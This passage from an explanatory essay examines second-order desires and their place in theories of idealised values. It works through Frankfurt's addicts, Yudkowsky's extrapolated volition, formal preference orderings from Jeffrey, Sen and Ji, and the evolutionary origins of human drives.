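# Having a drive and wanting to have it: second-order desires in theories of idealised values

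## Wants about wants, and the idea of idealised values

Many smokers crave cigarettes and wish they did not. Philosophers call this wish a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires. Since the 1970s they have used the idea to explain what it is to have a will of one's own, and to work out what is good for someone whose actual desires are ill-informed or conflict with one another. Many theories base a person's good, or her values, on the desires she would have under better conditions rather than the ones she has now. Any such theory needs an account of how to treat the smoker's craving and other drives that people would rather not have.

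A drive is a lasting disposition to seek or avoid something, such as hunger, fear, lust or the pursuit of status. It persists even when it is inactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) similarly distinguishes standing desires from occurrent ones. Ben may want new skates for two or three months but hardly think about them, and for most of that time his desire is a standing one. An occurrent desire is currently active in the mind, even if the person doesn't act on it. For example, a man can get up and make breakfast while his desire to stay in bed keeps him thinking about it. Someone who has just finished dinner has no occurrent desire for food but still has the drive. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real desires and treat standing desires as dispositions to produce them, but drives are dispositions on either view.

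A first-order desire is a desire for anything other than one's own desires, such as a snack, a cigarette, or the defeat of the New York Yankees. Drives are first-order desires. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give three cases. Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan has lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and would like it back. A person endorses a drive she has if, on considering it, she wants to have it, and disowns it if she wants to be rid of it. She may also have done neither, because she has never considered it.

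Desires also differ in the reason for wanting something. A terminal desire is for a thing for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is for a thing because of what it brings. Philosophers more often write "intrinsic" for "terminal". One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly.

Second-order desires can likewise be instrumental or intrinsic. One smoker wants to lose her craving only because she fears lung cancer, and she would not mind the craving if cigarettes were harmless. Another dislikes being controlled by any habit and would want the craving gone even if it did her no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the instrumental kind as typical. In its example, a drunken reveller wakes a man, who wants not to act on his urge to yell because he does not want rocks thrown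 at his window. If he also wants, for its own sake, to be a tolerant person, then not yelling is an instance of tolerance and not just a means to something else. The encyclopedia calls a desire for such an instance a "realizer" desire.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971) introduced the terms first-order and second-order desire in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* to explain what a person is. P. F. Strawson had identified persons as beings to which both mental and bodily descriptions apply, but Frankfurt objected that many animals fit that description. He also thought it conceivable that some non-humans are persons and some humans are not, so he was not looking for a trait that defines the human species. Other animals have desires and make choices, and a few seem to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought no other animal reflects on its desires and wants them to be different.

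His account also bears on an old question about freedom. On one familiar view, people act freely when nothing stops them from doing what they want. Notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College include a difficulty that a student raised for this view. Suppose someone wants to smoke and nothing prevents her, but she wishes she did not want to. She is doing what she wants, yet something seems to be missing from her freedom.

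Frankfurt begins by observing that we learn little from the fact that a person wants something. She may feel nothing, be unaware of the desire, believe she doesn't have it, or want something else far more. He therefore defines a person's will as her effective first-order desire, the one that moves her to act or would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from her intention, since she may firmly intend to do one thing but do another because a rival desire proves stronger.

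Under this definition of the will, "wanting to want" covers two different situations. Frankfurt illustrates one with a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug himself, because he thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to feel an actual pull towards taking the drug, not just the sensations that go with it. But he has no wish to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he cannot. Giving him the drug today might satisfy none of his desires. He has a second-order desire without the first-order desire it is about, and he does not want his will to change.

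In the other situation, a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him to act, not just one of the desires he has. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, meaning a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. Unlike the physician's wish, a second-order volition presupposes the desire it favours, at least in ordinary cases, because nobody can coherently want a desire to drive his actions now if he does not have it.

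Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions make a creature a person. He calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. On his account, very young children and all non-human animals with desires are wantons, and adults can be wantons when they act on desires about which they have no volition. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants and weigh one course of action against another, but it never asks whether its desires are worth having or cares which of them is strongest. Frankfurt admits that his usage is slightly arbitrary in one respect, since a creature might have second-order desires like the physician's but no second-order volitions, and for some purposes one might want to count it as a person.

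Two drug addicts show the difference. They have the same physiological condition, and both always give in. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain. He also has a second-order volition: he wants the desire to refrain to govern what he does. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, and he may plan carefully and go to some trouble to get the drug. But he has no preference about which desire prevails, so he neither wins nor loses when one of them does.

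Both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally his own. Nobody planted the craving in him, and when he takes the drug, he wants to take it. Frankfurt claims that by forming the volition, the addict identifies himself with one desire and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt can therefore say coherently that a force other than the addict's own makes him take the drug. This idea has long been influential in the theory of value because it seems to offer a way to separate the desires that represent a person from those that merely occur in her.

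Frankfurt builds his account of free will on the same structure. Freedom of action is, roughly, being free to do what one wants. Freedom of the will is being free to want what one wants to want, or more exactly to have the will one wants. The unwilling addict and the wanton both lack freedom of the will, but the addict feels its absence, while for the wanton it can never be a problem. Having this freedom doesn't require constant struggle. Some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without effort or forethought, while others are moved by nastiness instead.

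A third addict, the willing one, is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt argues that his will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But it moves him both because he is physiologically addicted and because he wants it to, so he still takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. The willing and unwilling addicts have the same drive, but in the terms set out above, the willing addict endorses it and the unwilling addict disowns it.

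Frankfurt does not require a second-order volition to express a moral judgement, or even a considered one. A person may form it capriciously, with no thought for what is at stake, and it is an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference. People can also have conflicting second-order desires, and if they do not resolve the conflict, they may end up with no volition about which desire should move them. There can also be desires of higher orders than the second, and critics later developed this point into a regress objection. Frankfurt's answer was that someone who commits herself decisively to a desire has settled the matter and leaves no higher-order question open.

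### Fred and the two boxes

Frankfurt asked what it is to have a will. Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a person can be said to want when her choice rests on a mistake. His essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on what goal to give a superintelligent AI, uses the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but there is a clear sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his "volition".

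Suppose a friend knows where the diamond is and wants to help Fred. She might tell him, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. She might even let him make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. But if she gives him box A and sees no problem because he got what he asked for, she has not helped him.

Yudkowsky explains why in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A and would have been happier with box B. He will predictably regret his choice. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and named box A only because he guessed that it was the one. If he had known the facts, he would have chosen box B. The four explanations agree in this example, but they are not equivalent. If Fred lost box A on the way home without opening it, he might feel no disappointment or regret about his choice, even though he had wanted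 the other box.

The last formulation, about what Fred would have chosen if he had known, can be generalised into a method called idealisation, which replaces a person's actual desires with those she would have under better conditions. Everyone does this in small ways. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an article on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to hold only lemonade. One brings her the lemonade, assuming she would have asked for it had she seen inside. The step is so short that people rarely notice taking it, and they say "Fred wants box B" without mentioning an imaginary Fred with better information.

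Better conditions may include time to think as well as the missing facts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky uses the term "extrapolated volition" for what a person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be.

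In the diamond, lemonade and banana cases, the correction doesn't change the person's aim. Fred's desire for box A was instrumental and rested on a false belief about where the diamond was. Without that belief, he would no longer want box A, but he would still want the diamond, which is why his choice was a mistake.

Another case in the LessWrong article concerns someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and is convinced that she does it out of the goodness of her heart. If she could see a printout of all her emotions at work, she would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and she would change her mind. She too would learn a fact, but one about her own motives, and it need not show that the ban would fail to achieve anything she hoped for. Part of the reason she would change her mind may be that she does not want bitterness to move her, and that is a second-order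 volition in Frankfurt's sense.

Yudkowsky observes that "We may want things we don't want to want", and would have the process ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition at all. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly connect this idea to Frankfurt. Starting from second-order desires, they suggest that what people want might be better understood as what they would want if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had come by their desires through processes they approve of. They place this suggestion among what philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, and ask whether a person who could choose her own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream.

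The smoker may know everything about tobacco, reason without error, and still both crave cigarettes and wish that she did not. Fred's desire for the diamond gave his friend a fixed point from which to correct Fred's choice of box, but the smoker has two desires that could serve as the fixed point. If her craving is part of what she values, then her wish to lose it is a wish to be rid of something she values. If the wish has the better claim to be the fixed point, the craving is more like Fred's guess about box A, which better conditions would remove. Yudkowsky counts hundreds of drives in human psychology, and for each one that its owner disowns, the same question arises of whether it belongs among her values because she has it or drops out because she does not want it.

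## How wanting to want differs from states that resemble it

A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want this" may want her craving gone, may only want to stay healthy, or may think that a sensible person would not smoke. Only the first is a second-order desire, because it is about the craving itself, and only such a desire can compete with the craving for a place among her values. A theory of idealised values therefore has to distinguish second-order desires from the states that resemble them.

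### Having a drive and wanting to have it

A person can have a drive or lack it, and in either case she may or may not want to have it. Many people have a good appetite and are glad of it. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) imagines a life in which tasteless capsules provide all our nourishment and we never feel hungry, and he expects the idea to make us uncomfortable. If we merely thought it worthwhile to eat when hungry, we would lose nothing by living this way, but we also think the hunger is worth having. Similarly, a eunuch can grieve for the sexual appetite itself as well as for the pleasures it led to.

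A person can also have a drive and want to be rid of it. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and a sign of his corrupt nature. He thinks they give him no reason to have sex, so he loses nothing by abstaining. Watson contrasts him with a celibate who values sex but gives it up because he decides that abstinence will make his life more fulfilling. Both men refuse to act on the drive, but the celibate need not wish to be rid of it.

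Some people lack a drive and wish they had it. A university handout, *Second Order Desires (Frankfurt)*, gives the example of a 19-year-old man who has no desire for sex with anyone. He believes other men his age have such desires, and he wishes he had them too.

Finally, someone may lack a drive and not want it. Watson remarks that to a person who has never craved tobacco, nothing could be harder to understand than ending a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. But "not wanting" is ambiguous. A non-smoker who refuses her first cigarette because she wants to stay free of the craving has a second-order desire. Another may never have thought about it and have no wish either way.

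### Telling a second-order desire from its neighbours

Suppose someone is sleepy, wants to be alert, and has only a can of caffeinated Mountain Dew. She hates the taste and doesn't want to drink it. If she liked it, she would drink it and wake up, so she wants to want it. This is a genuine desire about a desire, but it is purely instrumental. If she would stop wishing she liked Mountain Dew once she had a cup of coffee, she wanted to like it only because that would help her wake up.

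Better information can correct an instrumental second-order desire, just as it corrects Fred's choice of box. If the sleepy person learns that there is coffee in the next room, she will lose interest in liking Mountain Dew. But someone who wants, for its own sake, to be free of a craving need not lose that desire when she learns more.

Frankfurt's physician wants to crave a drug but not to take it. Watson adds that the physician wants a desire with a particular source, since he wants to know what an addict's craving is like and would learn little from a casual wish to try heroin. If the sensations alone would satisfy him, with no pull towards taking the drug, he wants an experience and has no second-order desire. If he does want the pull, he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the pull to lead him to take the drug. The young man in the handout may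 or may not have a second-order volition, since he might only want to know what his friends feel, or he might want desire to lead him to a partner.

In a footnote, Frankfurt allows an odd exception to his rule that a person can want a desire to move her to act only if she already has that desire. Someone may admire another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves her, even though he doesn't know what that desire is and may not have it himself.

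Judging a desire to be good or bad also differs from wanting to have it. Watson argues that people sometimes want things they don't value at all. His examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

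Watson identifies a person's values with the aims and principles that she would say, in a cool moment and without self-deception, make for a good and defensible life. Her values and her factual beliefs together yield judgements about what to do, and he calls the considerations that produce these judgements her valuational system. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her to act. The two systems need not coincide, but they overlap a good deal, because a supposed value that never inclined her to do anything would hardly count as hers.

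Watson distinguishes valuing something from wanting to want it. On his account, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires should prevail. If a woman decides that she ought to finish her work, her reasons for finishing it are also reasons to want her desire to work to prevail over her desire to go out. This second-order volition follows from her judgement about the work. David Lewis (1989), by contrast, defined valuing something as wanting to want it.

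A wish about a desire can also conflict with the person's own judgement. A man who wants a Porsche may wish he did not, but decide on reflection that he should get rid of the wish because it is spoiling his fun. One can learn his judgement by asking which of his desires he would defend as worth having, and his wishes about them by asking which he would like to lose. Watson gives two reasons to treat the answers with care. A strong desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so it is better to ask after the desire has subsided. Upbringing can also leave attitudes that sound like judgements. Someone taught that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it long after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

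Weakness of will, in which a person acts against her own better judgement, often accompanies a disowned desire, but either can occur without the other. In an excerpt from *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* reprinted in the post *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich contrasts someone who orders dessert an hour after resolving not to with someone who has been committed to inclusion all his life and still recoils at the sight of a disfigured face. The second person's recoil conflicts with the kind of person he wants to be, but he has not given in to any temptation.

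A person can feel conflicted about a temptation without having a second-order desire. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's argument that a person may resist a piece of cake because her desire for it conflicts with another first-order desire. If she would no longer want to lose her desire for cake once she was certain of never acting on it, she wants only to keep to her diet. Ji contrasts this with a killer who has decided not to kill but still wishes he had no desire to.

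It is harder to tell a second-order desire from the belief that one ought to have a certain preference. A commenter on *Stanovich on CEV* asks how to distinguish someone who would prefer to prefer not smoking from someone who merely thinks it good to believe that smoking is bad. One could ask the smoker whether she would take a safe pill that removed the craving if nobody would ever know. If she would refuse it, perhaps she has only accepted a respectable opinion. But she might also refuse because she wants to go on enjoying cigarettes more than she wants to lose the craving.

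Belief and desire are easy to confuse in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A highly reliable predictor puts a thousand dollars in an open box and either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box. The million is there only if the predictor expected the player to take the closed box alone. Olivia accepts arguments for taking only the closed box, but she suspects that she would want to take both if they were in front of her. She considers that desire irrational and wants to want only the closed box.

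If Olivia merely believed that rational people prefer one box, and did not mind being an exception, she would have no second-order desire. If she does mind, she has one, but it may be instrumental, like the wish to enjoy Mountain Dew, since the predictor pays a million dollars to people who prefer one box. To find out, one would have to ask whether she would still want to change if she knew she would never meet such a predictor.

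### Preferences among preferences

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), gave what Ji describes as the first formal illustration of a conflict between levels. It uses preferences, which compare two options, instead of desires. Let S stand for smoking and A for abstaining, and let the symbol ≻ mean "is preferred to". A heavy smoker has these two preferences:

1. S ≻ A
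2. (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

Line 1 means that she prefers smoking to abstaining. The brackets in line 2 contain preferences, and the line means that she would rather prefer abstaining than prefer smoking. The two lines do not contradict each other. She would contradict herself if she held both S ≻ A and A ≻ S, but line 2 does not attribute A ≻ S to her. It only ranks the state of having that preference above the state of having her actual one. The same notation covers four kinds of people:

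| First-order preference | Second-order preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S ≻ A | (S ≻ A) ≻ (A ≻ S) | A smoker who is content to prefer smoking |
| S ≻ A | (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A) | Jeffrey's smoker |
| A ≻ S | (S ≻ A) ≻ (A ≻ S) | A non-smoker who wishes she preferred smoking, like her friends |
| A ≻ S | (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A) | A non-smoker who is content to prefer abstaining |

Frankfurt's physician does not fit anywhere in this table. He wants to desire the drug but still prefer, overall, not to take it. The notation records only which option a person prefers overall, so it cannot express a wish to have a desire that is outweighed.

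Ji likewise distinguishes preferring a preference from desiring a desire. For him, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one had it. In his example, Amy comes home to unwashed dishes. She may be upset that the dishes are dirty, which concerns an outcome; that her husband deliberately chose not to wash them, which concerns his preference; or that he dislikes washing them even though he does it willingly, which concerns his desires.

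In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen examines the problems that arise when economists assume, as Edgeworth did in the nineteenth century, that self-interest alone moves people. In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he observes that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. Someone with no use for distinctions between these things may choose consistently, he writes, but "must be a bit of a fool".

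Sen's remedy is to rank the rankings themselves. With two options, smoking and abstaining, there are two strict rankings, and ordering them gives Jeffrey's line 2. With a third option, such as chewing nicotine gum, there are six. The ranking a smoker would most like to have might be abstaining first, then gum, then cigarettes. Her second choice might be gum first, then abstaining, then cigarettes, and her last choice might be her actual ranking, which puts cigarettes first. Ranking all six lets her count a partial change in her preferences as an improvement.

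Ji objects that Sen (1977) and the economist Albert Hirschman (1984) made the ranking of rankings a preference for being more moral, with higher numbers standing for more moral outcomes. In Ji's view, this is technically a first-order preference over numbers. A smoker could also agree that one ranking is more moral than another without wanting to have it, so the ranking of rankings does not by itself separate a second-order desire from a moral judgement.

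Sören Halldén (1980) proposed a way to measure how much a preference is worth to the person who has it, which Ji illustrates with four drinks. A patient likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, then gasoline. Brain surgery will destroy either his ability to tell water from gasoline or his ability to tell the two juices apart, and he can choose which to keep. He will keep the ability to tell water from gasoline, because more is at stake. By Halldén's rule, he should then also prefer a coin toss between water and grape juice to one between orange juice and gasoline, and he clearly would.

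Halldén's rule works only for preferences that the person already accepts, so Jeffrey's smoker falls outside it. Ji's own model makes room for her by separating the preference she has from the one she considers ideal. He assigns a value to an act of choosing, meaning the choice of an option x from a menu M:

V(x, M) = v(x) − v(r(M))

Here v measures how good an option is by the person's ideal preference, and r(M) is the option on the menu that she compares her choice with. In the simplest version of the model, she cares only about the act of choosing, not its consequences.

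Suppose that v is 1 for abstaining and 0 for smoking, and that both are on the menu. If the smoker compares her choice with the worst option, abstaining is worth 1 − 0 = 1 and smoking is worth 0 − 0 = 0, so she can be proud of abstaining. If she compares it with the best option, abstaining is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and smoking is worth 0 − 1 = −1, so she can feel guilty about smoking but not proud of abstaining. A choice from a menu with one option is always worth 0, because that option is both the best and the worst. A smoker who can feel pride would therefore like to keep cigarettes within reach and turn them down, while one who can only feel guilt loses nothing if someone takes them away.

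As long as both options are available, the two smokers rank abstaining above smoking by the same margin. Ji concludes more generally that behaviour on a fixed menu cannot distinguish a second-order preference of this kind from a first-order preference. Changing the menu, such as by throwing the packet away, is one kind of evidence for a second-order preference, but it is ambiguous, since someone may do this simply because she expects to give in and fears for her lungs. Ji accepts that preferences about outcomes strongly affect how people choose their menus, and he proposes two other tests. One estimates people's welfare by combining their choices with their reports of well-being. In the other, a person who cares only about money sees how several candidates chose in earlier games, then appoints one to divide a sum between the two of them. Her ranking of the candidates is a ranking of their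 preferences, but because these are other people's preferences, the test would not show whether a smoker wants to change her own.

Preferences can also go beyond the second order. In Stanovich's example, a smoker called John has the same two preferences as Jeffrey's smoker, and a third preference may favour either of them:

3a. [(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)] ≻ [S ≻ A]

3b. [S ≻ A] ≻ [(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)]

In 3a, John prefers his second-order preference, to prefer not smoking, over his first-order preference to smoke. Stanovich describes this as ratifying the second-order preference, and expects it to put more pressure on John to see his doctor, join a programme or stay out of smoky bars. In 3b, John still wishes he did not want to smoke, but this wish matters less to him than smoking does. He may then do little about the habit, and the wish may fade over time. The third preference compares two preferences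 of different orders that John already has, so it is largely a report of which one matters more to him. Stanovich thinks most people can realistically reach only about three levels outside social matters.

### Whether a conflict between levels is irrational

First-order and second-order preferences conflict when a person prefers one option to another but would rather have the opposite preference. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1993) called consistency between the two levels "rational integration", and Stanovich holds that smokers like John lack it. Stanovich adds that the struggle to make the levels agree can destabilise first-order preferences, so that they shift with the context and violate the basic axioms of utility theory. One such axiom is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. Stanovich thinks this instability is one reason humans are often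 less rational than bees by the standard of those axioms.

The comparison with bees suggests that integration is a modest achievement. A bee has no second-order preferences, so none of its preferences can conflict with them. John could become integrated either by giving up cigarettes or by ceasing to mind that he smokes. Requiring consistency doesn't determine which preference he should change. The disadvantage Stanovich describes arises only if the struggle makes John's preferences unstable. If they are stable, lines 1 and 2 violate none of the axioms.

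There is also an argument that a rational person must prefer the preferences she has. Suppose preferences matter to her only because of what they lead her to do. If she prefers smoking, a preference for smoking will get her what she prefers, while a preference for abstaining would lead her away from it. By her own standards she ought to keep the preference she has, and line 2 is a mistake. The argument depends on its first assumption, which few unhappy smokers would accept. A craving interrupts work and sleep even when it leads to no cigarette, and some people dislike being controlled by a habit.

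If preferences matter in these further ways, a person can put them into a single ordering along with everything else she cares about. Bruckner (2011), as Ji reports, argued that second-order preferences should be integrated into the analysis of first-order ones. A smoker might rank four situations like this, starting with the best:

1. She has no craving and abstains.
2. She has the craving and smokes.
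3. She has the craving and abstains.
4. She has no craving and smokes.

Suppose a smoker would most like to have no craving and not smoke, but if she has the craving, she would rather smoke than abstain. Tonight she has the craving, so she smokes. Tomorrow a clinic offers to remove it, and she accepts if the price is not too high. Both choices follow from the same ranking, and neither is irrational. If she had preferred abstaining with the craving to smoking with it, smoking tonight would have gone against her ranking.

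On this view, a second-order preference affects what a person should do only if her actions would change or maintain her first-order preferences. A smoker's wish to lose her craving therefore does not count directly against smoking tonight, but it counts indirectly if each cigarette strengthens the craving, which may well be true.

Two rivals to Bruckner's position give second-order preferences more power. One says they override first-order preferences whenever the two conflict, and the other says they add weight to the first-order preferences they favour. Both have trouble with idle wishes. Suppose a careful saver has a passing wish to be someone who prefers to spend. If that wish overrode her preference for saving, she ought to start spending at once. If it only added weight, it would still give her a further reason to spend. On Bruckner's view, which uses a single ordering, she can compare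 what she would gain and lose by becoming a spender, and she may well decide to go on saving.

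## What evolution selected for and what a person cares about

A person has to know how much a drive matters to her before she can compare what she would gain and lose by changing it. She cannot infer this from why the drive evolved. Hunger, lust and fear helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but it does not follow that these drives are important to the people who have them now, or that wishing to lose one is a mistake. That inference confuses what natural selection favoured, what the drive makes a person seek, and what she wants to want.

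Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, a measure of how well an organism's traits spread its genes, counting effects on relatives. A rare gene variant that a woman carries has about an even chance of turning up in her sister too. A trait that makes her help her sister can therefore spread even if it costs her children of her own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition in a formula in 1964:

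rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring her relative has as a result, and r is how closely they are related, which is 1/2 for full sisters. If the woman has one fewer child because she helps, selection favours helping only if her sister has more than two extra children as a result. The formula has no term for either sister's happiness or desires.

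| Drive | Why selection favoured it | What it aims at | What its owner may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for sugar | Sugar provided scarce calories | Sweet food | To like sweet food less |
| Lust | Sex led to offspring | Sex with an attractive partner | To keep the drive but have no children |
| Parental love | Children who received care were likelier to survive | The child's well-being | To love an adopted child just as much |

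The last column varies from person to person. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that he enjoys chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and that he would be happy for someone to redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. He wants to keep the taste, whereas Mary, in the example from Muehlhauser and Helm, wishes she did not want cake at all.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

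The zoologist Ernst Mayr used a migrating bird to explain the difference between the first two columns. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and considered them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution. The days had grown short enough to make the warbler ready to migrate. Finally, a mass of cold air passed over that day.

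Mayr calls the short days and cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes of the flight. The ultimate causes are the winter shortage of insects and the bird's genetic constitution, which worked through natural selection over thousands of generations. The warbler doesn't have to know anything about winter. It responds to day length and temperature because earlier birds that did so tended to survive.

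The two kinds of explanation do not compete. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who noted that earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. An experimenter then showed that even the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land, grow legs if they eat thyroid gland. Thyroid hormone is a proximate cause and the advantage of legs on land is an ultimate one, so the experiment does not refute the earlier explanation. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division, into four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved.

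A person's reason for doing something is usually closer to a proximate cause than to an evolutionary one. A man eating a second slice of cake may say he is eating it because it tastes good. He would be wrong to add that he is eating it to store energy for a famine, even though famines may be part of why cake tastes good to humans.

According to Mayr, animals can act purposefully because their genes and experience have programmed them to seek food or avoid predators, but natural selection has no purposes. People often talk about what evolution "wants", which is harmless as shorthand for what tends to spread genes. But nobody intended us to spread our genes, so a person who doesn't is not disobeying anyone.

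An ultimate explanation is also about the past. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about past environments that lasted long enough for selection to act. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, add that present selection pressures play no part in explaining organisms' current design. Except by chance, organisms behave adaptively today only to the extent that present conditions resemble the past in the ways their adaptations rely on.

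### Why people have no drive for fitness

Tooby and Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", and Yudkowsky's essay of that name applies the idea to taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them were better fed and left more children. The same taste buds now lead people to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Overeating may even reduce how many children they have, but it hasn't been common for long enough for selection to have changed the taste buds.

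Yudkowsky compares a taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer planned it to turn screws, but its metal does not change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. It may cut someone's hand, and other people may use it as a weapon or a chisel. In the same way, the history that produced a taste for sugar, the foods that satisfy it, its effects on health and its importance to the eater are all different things.

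"Executing adaptations" and "maximising fitness" do not describe the same behaviour at two levels, as "executing instructions" and "maximising its chance of winning" do for a chess program. The program compares positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and it will abandon an opening that starts to lose. The man with the cake is not comparing numbers of descendants, and he would still like cake if he learned that it was leaving him with fewer.

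It would have been simpler, in one way, if people just wanted to maximise their inclusive fitness. They would not need a separate desire for food, because they would eat whenever they knew that eating would help them reproduce, and they would stop eating sweets once sweets did harm. Yudkowsky considers such a creature possible in principle. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he explains why selection produced creatures with many separate desires instead:

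1. The link between behaviour and reproduction is long. Eating fruit in autumn helps an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Animals before the hominids could not foresee such a chain of events.
2. They could learn from rewards that came soon after an action. Selection therefore favoured brains that treated certain events as rewarding, such as eating something sweet or driving off a rival, because these events had reliably led to reproduction.
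3. When hominids developed a more general ability to plan, they used it to get the things they already found rewarding. Adding planning to the existing rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole brain around a single goal.
4. Selection works by small changes to what already exists, and cannot redesign a brain all at once as an engineer might. The separate rewards therefore remained.

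A desire for fitness would also have been of little use to someone who didn't know what promotes it. No one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently come to understand many of its causes.

The second step assumes that rewards can guide an animal that has no picture of the wider world. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* supports this with results from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards. In the "model-free" kind, the program stores no model of how one situation leads to another. It follows a rule for choosing actions, compares the reward it gets with the reward it predicted, and adjusts the rule to reduce the difference. For some problems, this approaches the best possible rule. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain also seem to signal such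 differences, since they respond to unexpected signs of a coming reward but not to rewards that arrive as expected.

Spurrett infers that simple preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He advises caution, because programmers often solve part of the problem in advance. A chess-learning program, for example, does not have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. His argument shows that events could have happened in the order Yudkowsky describes, but not that they did.

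Planning lets people satisfy old drives in ways their ancestors never encountered. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander remarks that evolution gave him hunger, but he had to work out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Some of these ways have no connection with reproduction. Spurrett (2018) notes in *The Descent of Preferences* that sweeteners with no food value trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Contraception allows people to have sex without conceiving, and adoption allows them to raise children who share no recent ancestors with them. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having about 2.3 children each, down from 3.3 in 1990. Many couples who use contraception have as much sex as they want and feel no unmet desire for descendants.

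### Stanovich's robots

The gap between fitness and desire means that something can be good for a person's genes and bad for her. Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) is about this conflict. He takes his terms from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes are replicators, which pass on their structure in copies, and organisms are vehicles, which carry the replicators and deal with the environment. Dawkins also described organisms as robots that genes built to help the genes survive. A gene's "interests" are whatever would make copies of it more common in the population, though the gene doesn't want anything.

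Stanovich thinks that genes make copies of themselves and people do not, so the common belief that genes exist so that we can reproduce ourselves is backwards. A child gets half of each parent's genes, and by the fifth generation a descendant has about one thirty-second of them. Dawkins observed that Elizabeth II was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror and probably carried none of his genes. So a person cannot easily claim her genes' interests as her own on the grounds that she will live on in her descendants.

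Genes can influence behaviour closely or loosely. A bacterium's genes may specify what it does in a few circumstances. A longer-lived animal meets situations that no fixed list of responses could cover, so selection may favour general goals together with the intelligence to pursue them. *The Robot's Rebellion* calls these a short leash and a long leash. Stanovich compares them to driving a car and sending a robot to explore Mars. The driver can steer from moment to moment, but signals take so long to reach Mars that engineers have to give the robot goals and let it work out how to achieve them.

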